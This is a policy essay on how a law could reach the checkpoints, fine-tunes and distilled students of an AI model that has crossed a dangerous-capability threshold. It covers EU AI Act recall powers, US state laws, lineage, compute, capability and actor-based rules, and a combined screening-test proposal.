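Suppose the developer accepted P's risks in month 9 and used P as the reference for S, which scored no higher on quick biology benchmarks. S therefore went on sale without outside evaluation. In month 10 P loses its status as a safe reference. The developer has six months, until month 16, to find another safe reference model that S matches. Otherwise it must treat S as subject to the whole safety chapter and complete every step it skipped. The rule is necessary because the comparison showed only that S was about as dangerous as P or less so. Once P proves dangerous, S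 might still be harmless, but the comparison is no longer evidence of that.

Six months is a long time to keep selling a model that may pose a weapons risk. The Code's figure of 20 business days for a typical evaluation suggests that a developer could get a first answer about one model in a month. Under the Code, developers should also guard against outside attackers such as a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such a group could start and finish an operation before the six-month deadline.

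There are some reasons to prefer the longer period. A developer with ten small models cleared against the same flagship would need 200 business days, or about 40 weeks, to test them one after another with a single team. Hurried tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. A reference model can also lose its status for reasons that barely affect its siblings, such as a flaw in a filter that only the flagship uses.

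The better reading of the rule is that a developer has at most six months to complete the skipped assessment but should add temporary protection, such as stricter filters on S, within days. Signatories promise to sell or use a model only while they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. They must also update a model's report after serious incidents involving a "similar" model, which the Code defines to include reference models and the models cleared against them. The Code would be clearer if it stated this reading of the rule.

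The rule is also narrow because it covers only models assessed by comparison with a reference model, regardless of descent. It would not apply to F, or to S if the developer had assessed S in full. It also depends on one company knowing about both models. The Code allows a signatory to use another company's model as its reference if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A partner that did this might never learn that the reference had failed, because the Code does not require the original developer to tell it.

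Delays can also add up. If a developer cleared one model by comparing it with P, and then a smaller model by comparing it with the first, the smaller model's six months would begin only when the first model stopped qualifying as a reference, perhaps at the end of the first model's own six months. The Code makes this difficult by requiring most reference models to have completed the full assessment, but it does not expressly rule it out.

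### Finding the copies

A developer can't warn the holders of C2 unless it knows who they are. It would find this out mainly through the Code's register of stored weights. The register's stated aim is accountability over all copies, and nobody has published or deleted C2, so it seems the register should include the partner's machines. But the measures around it, such as alerts when someone copies weights to a device the signatory does not manage, make most sense inside the developer's own network. The partner's data centre is full of devices the developer does not manage, so the developer can list the data centre's address in the register but can't check what happens there.

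A recall also needs more than a list of locations. A useful entry for C2 would give the file's hash, the month the developer saved it, the delivery date, the recipient, whether the recipient could pass it on, and any known descendants. The partner could use the hash to search its storage for exact copies of C2 but not for F, so it must keep a similar record of its own fine-tunes.

Regulators may have less information about which copies exist. After OpenAI's agents had caused a series of security incidents, a journalist asked the European Commission about its powers at a briefing on 11 September 2026. The Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to the German trade-press article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It may have known and preferred not to say. For a recall, it would need to know which versions were available,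 including which earlier checkpoints had gone to partners.

### What each holder can be made to do

The practical limits depend on who controls the machine that holds the weights.

| Where the copy is | Notice | Suspension | Deletion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, with customers using an interface | Lets customers plan for the change | Immediate and complete | Customers have no weights to delete | Cutting access has the same effect |
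| Cloud company's servers | Starts the shutdown | Fast, if the company cooperates | Must include backups and customers' fine-tunes | Works for hosted copies |
| Partner's machines | Essential, since the partner must act | Depends on the partner, unless the developer controls a key | Partner can do it but can't fully prove it | Works with an honest partner |
| Published files | Reaches attackers as well as defenders | Possible only at known download sites | Impossible overall | Slows new downloads |

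Interface access gives the developer the most options. It can switch P off, move customers to another version, or add a filter for one dangerous subject. It can also search its logs from before month 10 for signs that someone had already found the ability. If customers fine-tuned P through the interface, their versions are on the developer's servers too, so the developer can suspend and test them. It can't take back the answers customers have already received, and anyone who collected enough of them could still train a student.

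The European Commission regards a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository as the model's provider, and the same reasoning should apply when a cloud company hosts the weights. A regulator would therefore address the developer, who would have to instruct the cloud company because it controls the machines. The contract between them should allow for this. If the cloud company has let customers export fine-tuned weights, shutting down the hosted copies would leave those exports running elsewhere.

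For copies on a partner's machines, the developer depends mostly on its contract with the partner. The AI Act requires a provider to keep its documentation up to date for companies that build the model into AI systems, and a newly discovered dangerous ability ought to appear there. But the provider only has to make the documents available, not send a warning, and a partner that uses C2 only for its own research may not be entitled to them. The Code's recitals encourage agreements with licensees and downstream modifiers to share information about risk, but don't prescribe their terms.

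A contract for C2 could fill the gap by requiring the partner to stop using the weights when notified, keep a list of everything it makes from them and ask before passing them on. It should also name people on both sides who can act on a weekend. The partner will want something in return, such as a replacement model or a refund, and the developer will find these terms much easier to agree in month 8 than in month 10.

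Contracts can also change who must answer to European regulators. Suppose the developer supplied C2 to a partner outside the EU, which sold a product containing it inside the EU. The Commission would treat the developer as the model's provider unless the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, in which case the partner would be the provider. One clause can therefore make the partner responsible for a European recall, even though it holds the weights but knows little about how they became dangerous.

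Technical controls can make a partner's promise easier to enforce. For unreleased weights, the Code recommends encryption, keys kept on a dedicated security chip, decryption only into temporary memory and, where appropriate, hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. If the partner ran C2 under the same arrangement, with keys that expired every week, the developer could stop C2 by not renewing the key. The partner would also have to fine-tune inside the protected hardware, or the developer could not stop F in the same way. And it would have to accept that a dispute, or a fault at the developer's end, could shut down its business.

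Most of these tools stop working once someone publishes the weights. The developer can remove the files from its own page and ask other sites to do the same, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep, compress or merge them. A licence clause requiring users to delete the model on request would probably disqualify it from the AI Act's open-source exemptions, which require that people be free to use, modify and redistribute the model. Systemic-risk models do not get those exemptions anyway, so P's developer would lose nothing under the Act by including such a clause, but anonymous downloaders might ignore it.

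As worded, the Code's security duty ends when a model is published, no matter who publishes it. If a thief posted C2 online, the developer would no longer have to protect its own copy of C2, which is reasonable. The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one might then also cover C1. Because C1 is an earlier stage of the same training, its theft would add little to the harm already done by C2's release. The exemption would be dangerous if applied to an unrelated model that is weaker overall but much better at, say, designing pathogens.

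### What the Commission can require

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". This power has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Separately, the Commission can request risk reduction, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. The recall power has no such condition, though the Commission would find a recall hard to justify without similar evidence.

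Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This might be the quickest route for C2, because the developer could offer to have the partner's copy disabled within a week and the Commission could make that binding. Providers have more room to contest a formal request, partly because the Act gives them procedural rights borrowed from the EU's general regulation on product enforcement, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024).

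The word "recall" is less clear for a model than for a product. The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models (European Commission, *Article 3*, as it stood before the amendments of July 2026). Recall means any measure aiming to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. By analogy, withdrawing P's family would stop new deliveries, and recalling it would deal with the copy the partner already has. Since a recall is a measure "aiming to achieve" a result, a developer that did everything reasonable and still failed to recover a copy would arguably have complied.

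The Commission treats C2 as a stage of P, so a request to recall the model can include C2 even if all the evidence came from tests of P. It is less clear that such a request would include F, which an outsider made.

Article 93 is also addressed only to providers, and the partner usually isn't one, so the Commission would have to ask P's developer to recover a file from a machine the developer doesn't control. If the partner sells a product built on F, that product is an AI system. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems mainly where the same company or group made both the model and the system. National authorities supervise other systems, except those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Stopping C2 and F could therefore require both a Commission request to the developer and separate action against the partner by one or more national authorities.

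By late November 2026 the Commission was still gathering information, though its spokesman had said at the September briefing that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, not 29 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. It also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to be ready to use measures up to market removal and fines. The letter argued that the EU relies too much on providers' own declarations and should be able to check them. For a recall of copies, that would mean checking a developer's list of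 recipients as well as its test results.

### How far product recalls are a precedent

Article 93 takes its vocabulary from product law, where recalls are routine. A manufacturer that discovers a faulty heater can trace the batch, warn the shops and the public, and offer buyers a refund. Several parts of this process carry over to AI models. File hashes can replace batch numbers, a register of recipients can replace the retailer's records, and buyers who did nothing wrong get their money back. The maker pays because it designed the product and was best placed to test it.

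The physical side of a product recall does not carry over to models. A heater returned to the factory can't burn down a house, but a partner that sends back C2's weights may still have a copy. Of the three aims in the Act's definition of recall for systems, return is therefore nearly useless for a model, and taking it out of service or disabling it matters much more. Models can also have descendants, so a recall of C2 that didn't mention F would leave the partner free to run a model with the same knowledge.

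A model recall would also have to be faster than a product recall. Owners of a faulty heater usually want to return it, so a manufacturer can spend months reaching the last of them. A few people might want a dangerous model because of its fault, and a public notice would tell them where to look. A developer could meet a recall duty limited to copies it controls, like the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047, but that duty would not cover C2, the copy on the partner's machines, where a recall would be most useful.

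### What a rule needs to specify

A rule needs a look-back period, within which it treats earlier copies as suspect. Starting the period when the crossing is recognized would exclude C2 and F. In principle it should start when the model crossed the threshold, but nobody knows that date in month 10. A practical alternative is to start it at the last full test that the model family passed. If C1 passed a thorough test, including fine-tuning on dangerous subjects, at the end of month 5, C2 and everything after it are suspect until they are tested. Developers would have a reason to test often, since each pass would shorten the period. Better test methods could still undermine an old result, so the regulator should be able to extend the period when they do. The register of recipients must be kept for at least as long as the look-back period, because nobody can follow up an unrecorded delivery.

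The developer should notify the regulator and every direct recipient, and each recipient should notify those it supplied, because P's developer may not know who uses F. The Code's existing deadlines run from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to health or property, but all require an incident involving the model. A developer that recognises a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it need only update its report within a "reasonable" time, and the report goes to the AI Office, not to the partner. Five days, the Code's deadline for reporting stolen weights, would be a sensible limit for warning known holders. The warning should identify the files by hash and name the general area of danger, without describing how to bring out the ability.

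No method can prove that a holder has deleted every copy. A rule can require several weaker kinds of evidence together, such as storage logs, a signed statement naming the devices and the descendants, destruction of the encryption keys, and inspection by an independent laboratory where the danger is severe. A false statement should carry a heavy penalty, because a hash or a weight test can identify a copy of C2 that turns up later. The regulator or the laboratory should keep one sealed copy as evidence of when the model became dangerous.

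The partner in this example did nothing wrong. It bought C2 lawfully and spent about $6.9 million on F, at the prices used earlier for S. If the rule punished the partner for the months before it was warned, or made it bear the whole loss, the partner would have good reason to keep quiet about its copies. Its liability should begin when it receives the warning, and it should have enough time to move its customers unless the danger is acute. It should also be allowed to keep F if tests show that F lacks the ability and can't easily regain it. The developer should normally pay for those tests and for a replacement, because it chose to deliver C2 and holds the training records that would show what to look for.

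Nobody can recall published weights, so the rule should not promise a recall. It can require the developer to stop distributing the files, ask the main hosting sites to do the same, and stop releasing further training or tools that would make the old weights more dangerous. After that, money is better spent on protecting the likely targets. If the dangerous ability is hacking, the developer can give software makers early access to a strong model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It should warn the software makers privately before issuing any public notice, because the notice will also reach people who already have the files.

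## Choosing how far a rule should reach

A look-back period and a duty to warn holders determine when a rule applies. Legislators also have to decide which related models it covers, and they can select them by descent, training compute, tested capability or the company that holds them. Existing law relies mainly on compute, though the EU adds a secondary capability test, and California and New York impose heavier duties on large companies.

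### Four ways to choose

A lineage rule covers every relative of a model known to be dangerous until someone shows that the relative is safe. Its main advantage is speed. When the developer recognises in month 10 that P has crossed a capability threshold, nobody has tested C1, C2, F or S for the dangerous ability, but the rule covers all of them immediately. It also puts the burden of proof on the companies that have the weights and training logs.

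A compute rule covers only relatives trained with more than a set number of operations. Companies can work out whether the rule applies to them before training starts, and a high threshold spares small firms. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why such rules suited the years when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training. Regulators could see who was scaling by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict the result from "scaling laws", which relate the size of a training run to the model's performance.

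A capability rule tests each relative separately. In principle it is the most accurate of the four, because it measures danger directly. A student trained on P's customer-service conversations would pass, and a cheap fine-tune that could guide someone through making a weapon would fail.

An actor-based rule places duties on large developers and covers whatever they hold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI with finance, where American regulators often set rules by an institution's type and size because financial products change quickly. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve each product, and a drug changes little after it ships.

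Under their proposal, a covered developer would report regularly on dangerous new abilities in any model it was "training, storing, or deploying". It would also report major decisions likely to add serious risk, whether it called them releasing a new model or changing an old one. P's developer would therefore have to report on C1, which it only stores, and on S, and nobody would have to decide whether S is a stage of P. Handing C2 to the partner could count as a major decision. Training P alone would have cost about $556 million at the prices used earlier, so its developer would probably exceed the threshold once salaries and other experiments were included.

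### The invented family under each rule

The table applies existing, repealed and vetoed rules to five relatives of P. The last column shows a *rebuttable lineage presumption*, under which the law treats each relative as having P's dangerous ability until its holder proves otherwise.

| Relative | EU AI Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Original RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Lineage presumption |
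|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, in storage | In, as a stage of P | In, but no public report while unreleased | In | In | In; developer can rebut |
| C2, two copies | In, as a stage of P; developer is the provider | In; developer owed a report in month 8 | In | In; shutdown duty covers only the developer's copy | In; each holder answers for its own copy |
| F | Partner usually not a provider | Partner probably has no duties | Partner too small to have duties | Probably out, through a drafting flaw | In; partner can rebut |
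| S, made in-house | Ordinary duties only, unless highly capable | Out | In if its compute cost more than $5 million | Out | In; developer can rebut |
| S, made by an outsider | Same, with the outsider as provider | Out | Outsider usually too small to have duties | Out | In, if the outsider admits descent or a regulator can show it |

All the rules cover C1 and C2, but only the presumption covers F and both versions of S regardless of compute, cost or company size. Which models a rule covers has little to do with how dangerous they are. C1 has had no reinforcement learning and sits unused on a server, while the partner may have trained F for the kind of task that worries regulators.

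California and New York already require safety frameworks from large developers, but only for frontier models, so a small change could bring the in-house S within their laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations would subject all of a developer's risky activities to regulation. Under it, P would bring its developer under the law, and the developer's duties would cover S.

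### Harmless relatives caught and dangerous ones missed

A rule based on lineage covers the largest number of harmless models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that distillation is common practice. Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. If many companies had trained on P's answers, what its developer discovered in month 10 could put much of the industry under suspicion.

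Sokhansanj also doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek generated only 150,000 of these, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, yet its models are among the strongest in China. These figures are weak evidence that distillation matters little, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own models, and DeepSeek may have learned from other models. But they are a good reason not to infer a student model's ability from the amount of text it received.

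Compute rules catch few harmless related models at first, but more as computing becomes cheaper. Their worst errors are the models they miss. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. California encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below its compute threshold, as Gluck notes, and New York left the provision out.

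Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a better model design and its developer uses that design in a smaller model. The smaller model might be dangerous because of the covered model's work, even though it has none of the covered model's weights and never trained on its answers. A lineage rule could extend descent to ideas, but regulators would then have to judge how much of an invention came from the model rather than from people. It is better to limit descent to weights and training text, and accept that the rule will miss such models.

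A capability rule can miss a danger that arises only when models are used together. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's strongest model is a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, while a much weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could be dangerous. This could easily happen in P's family if the developer filtered biology out of a new version and kept an old checkpoint that had learned it. An actor-based rule handles this better because it covers everything the developer holds.

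An actor-based rule misses anything the large developer does not hold, which here includes F, the outsider's S and the partner's copy of C2. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and write that they have no "very good answer" for regulating those companies. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, suggests that regulating them will get harder with time, because the cost of reproducing an ability tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated it, which gives more people a reason to acquire it. For relatives, the problem can begin even earlier, because the partner had C2 before P was finished.

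### Testing costs and evasion

Testing every relative separately would be slow. One team would need 620 business days, or about two and a half years, to test 31 saved checkpoints at the Code of Practice's 20 business days each. A compute rule needs almost no testing. The burden of a lineage rule depends on how hard it is for a holder to prove that a model is safe.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule triggered by dangerous ability gives developers a reason not to test for it. A developer that never tests C1 never learns that the rule covers it. A lineage presumption removes this incentive for relatives such as C1, which stay under the rule until someone tests them. But it strengthens the incentive not to test P, because one bad result now burdens the whole family. A lineage rule therefore needs a separate duty to test the most advanced models on a fixed schedule, which large developers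 are best able to carry out.

Compute thresholds give companies a reason to stop just below them. They also raise questions about what to count, such as a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier checkpoint, or an experimental technique that produced no improvement. States may answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that three states have enacted laws requiring frontier safety frameworks.

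A company could try to escape an actor-based rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the tests of common control in banking law. New York's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's and treats a group of people "acting in concert" as a single person. These provisions would catch a sham subsidiary, but they would be less useful if P's developer licensed C1 to an independent start-up that did the risky training itself.

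Evading a lineage rule takes more deception. A company can hide a fine-tune's origins by altering the weights or making a false declaration, though weight comparisons are hard to defeat. Hiding distillation is much easier if the developer has not watermarked the teacher model's text.

### Open-weight developers and academics

Actor-based rules put the least burden on people who publish or study small models, since almost none of them spend close to $1 billion. Compute rules burden them slightly more, provided that modifiers count only the compute they used themselves. A capability rule could cost a university group more than it can afford if the group had to run a full bioweapons evaluation on every fine-tune.

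An unlimited lineage presumption would also affect anyone who builds on public weights. If P's developer published P, every fine-tune of a downloaded copy would fall under the presumption, even one made to sort recipes. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Sokhansanj fears that poorly targeted restrictions would leave AI development to a few companies with the most computing power and user data.

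In *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's critique of the original act, Eden called the distillation clause a trap. He imagined a start-up with $30 million in capital that spent $5 million on a distilled model and then needed the safety protocols of a giant company. He probably misread the act, because its duties applied only to large developers. But his example is a fair warning about what a lineage rule would do without a limit on company size or a cheap way to show that a model is safe.

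New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, but California has no such exemption. An exemption for the researcher also does not cover everyone who later obtains the model. If a university published a dangerous fine-tune of P, a company that downloaded it would have the same file but not the university's exemption. Academics should therefore be exempt from fees and most paperwork, but they should still have to secure a model that someone has warned them about.

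The developer that publishes the original weights can do most of the testing, as OpenAI did when it tested hostile fine-tunes of gpt-oss. If the model stays below the threshold in such tests, the rule should exempt only modifiers who use less compute than the testers did.

### Can a rule follow a chain of students?

The main objection to any lineage rule is that chains of distillation could make it too broad and too hard to prove to be useful. Suppose S is distilled from P, T from S, and another student from T. After a few rounds, the maker of the last model may not know that P was involved, and no outsider could prove it. Companies also train on public text that contains answers from one another's models, so almost every new model might descend from P in some way.

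One response is to limit the rule to a set number of generations. The original RAISE Act in effect stopped after one, covering S but not T. A fixed limit gives companies certainty, because they need to know only what their models trained on and perhaps where that text came from. But the right number depends on how much ability passes from teacher to student. If each student closed 80 per cent of the gap between its starting point and its teacher's ability, the third in a chain would still have about half of P's advantage. If each closed 20 per cent, slightly more than the best students in the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, the second would have 4 per cent of it.

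Companies could also deliberately use up the permitted generations by having S rewrite P's answers for T. At the prices used earlier, this would cost about $140,000 for a trillion tokens. To prevent this, the law should treat P's answers as P's own even after another model has rewritten them.

Companies can also exempt a model from the rule by having it pass a light capability test. Its descent then no longer matters, and a regulator need not reconstruct the chain of models it came from. The test also reduces the harm of a false accusation, since an innocent company can clear itself in a few days without accounting for its training data.

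Neither reply helps against a company that successfully hides a student. Developers also cannot rely on preventing the copying. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone, such as making distillation more expensive or the resulting models worse, are unlikely to remove the incentive, and that governments might need broader tools. When an outsider trains a student in secret, a lineage rule mainly punishes lying once someone finds evidence. The rule is far easier to enforce against a developer's own students, because its records show where they came from and its staff know.

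### A combined rule

Combining these approaches can offset the weaknesses of each. A workable rule would start with large developers, treat a model as suspect if it descends from one that crossed the threshold, and clear it if it passes testing.

1. **Regular tests.** Large developers test their most advanced models on a fixed schedule, so that ignorance does not delay recognition.
2. **A limited presumption.** When P crosses a threshold in one subject, such as biological weapons, the presumption applies only to that subject. It covers all models that share weights with P and fall within the look-back period. It covers students for two generations, but only if their makers chose to train on P's answers in that subject. Text that a company happened to collect from the public web does not count, unless the company published it there itself.
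3. **A temporary hold.** Holders can keep serving existing customers, with stricter filters, but cannot give the model to anyone new until it passes.
4. **A screening test.** A tester takes the version with the fewest safeguards, trains it briefly on the dangerous subject and runs a set of automated questions. A model that scores well below P passes for that subject. Any other model needs a full evaluation, or its holder must treat it like P.
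5. **Duties by control.** Whoever holds the weights must secure them and make them available for testing. P's developer must supply the test, warn the recipients it knows about and pay for testing copies that it delivered.

Step 4 has to be cheap. A budget of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $14,000 and would be enough to train a trillion-parameter model on 1.7 billion tokens. If the rule instead set the budget at 1 per cent of the original training compute, testing C2 would cost nearly $5 million.

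Suppose P has 200 relatives, of which 20 are dangerous. If the screening test catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, 19 dangerous and 18 harmless models go on to full evaluation, and one dangerous model is missed. At 20 business days each, the 37 evaluations take 740 team-days, whereas fully evaluating all 200 relatives would take 4,000. These error rates are invented, and nobody should adopt such a test before measuring the real ones on families that have already been fully evaluated.

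The screening test would not suit C1. DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero suggests that a base model can improve greatly through long reinforcement learning, and $14,000 of further training would not reproduce that improvement. Checkpoints from P's own training run should therefore go straight to full evaluation or keep the same protection as P. This would burden the developer very little in C1's case, because nobody uses C1 and the developer already has a secure place for P.

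The developer should evaluate C2 first, because F inherited C2's abilities. If C2 doesn't show the dangerous ability even after serious attempts to bring it out, and the partner trained F on something unrelated, the screening test is enough for F. If C2 does show the ability, F needs a full evaluation too. The partner has to give the testers access to F, since the developer has none.

The screening test suits the in-house S better, because the developer knows exactly which of P's answers S trained on. If those answers were all customer-service conversations, the presumption wouldn't apply. An outsider that admits training S on P's biology answers would have to put S through the same test. If it denies this, a watermark or other evidence of distillation could justify an order to test S, but a fine should require records showing that the outsider lied.

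American legislation offers precedents for dividing duties by control. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents only for the derivatives they controlled. Governor Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum for the original RAISE Act that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of its knowledge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the passage. Under a similar rule, if F were involved in an incident, P's developer could report what it knew about C2 without guessing what the partner had done.

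The combined rule is more complicated than a compute limit, which makes it harder to defend politically. In another passage of her memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Limiting the presumption to one subject and stating the test budget in advance would answer part of that objection. Legislators could also begin with shared weights, where inheritance is clearest and easiest to prove, and add students later. Sokhansanj proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards and whether existing open models already offer the same help. If students turn out to gain little in the subjects that matter, the presumption should exclude them.

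California could consider changes of this kind soon. According to Gluck, its Department of Technology may recommend new definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" to the legislature before 1 January 2027. New York's regulators can write rules directly, but they would probably need the legislature's help to cover S, because the amended act defines a frontier model by compute. The disclosure statements that New York will require from large frontier developers could still be useful. As the law stands, they must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the developer must renew them every two years or when ownership of a frontier model changes. If the state also required a confidential list of everyone who had received the weights, it would know whom to warn about C2.
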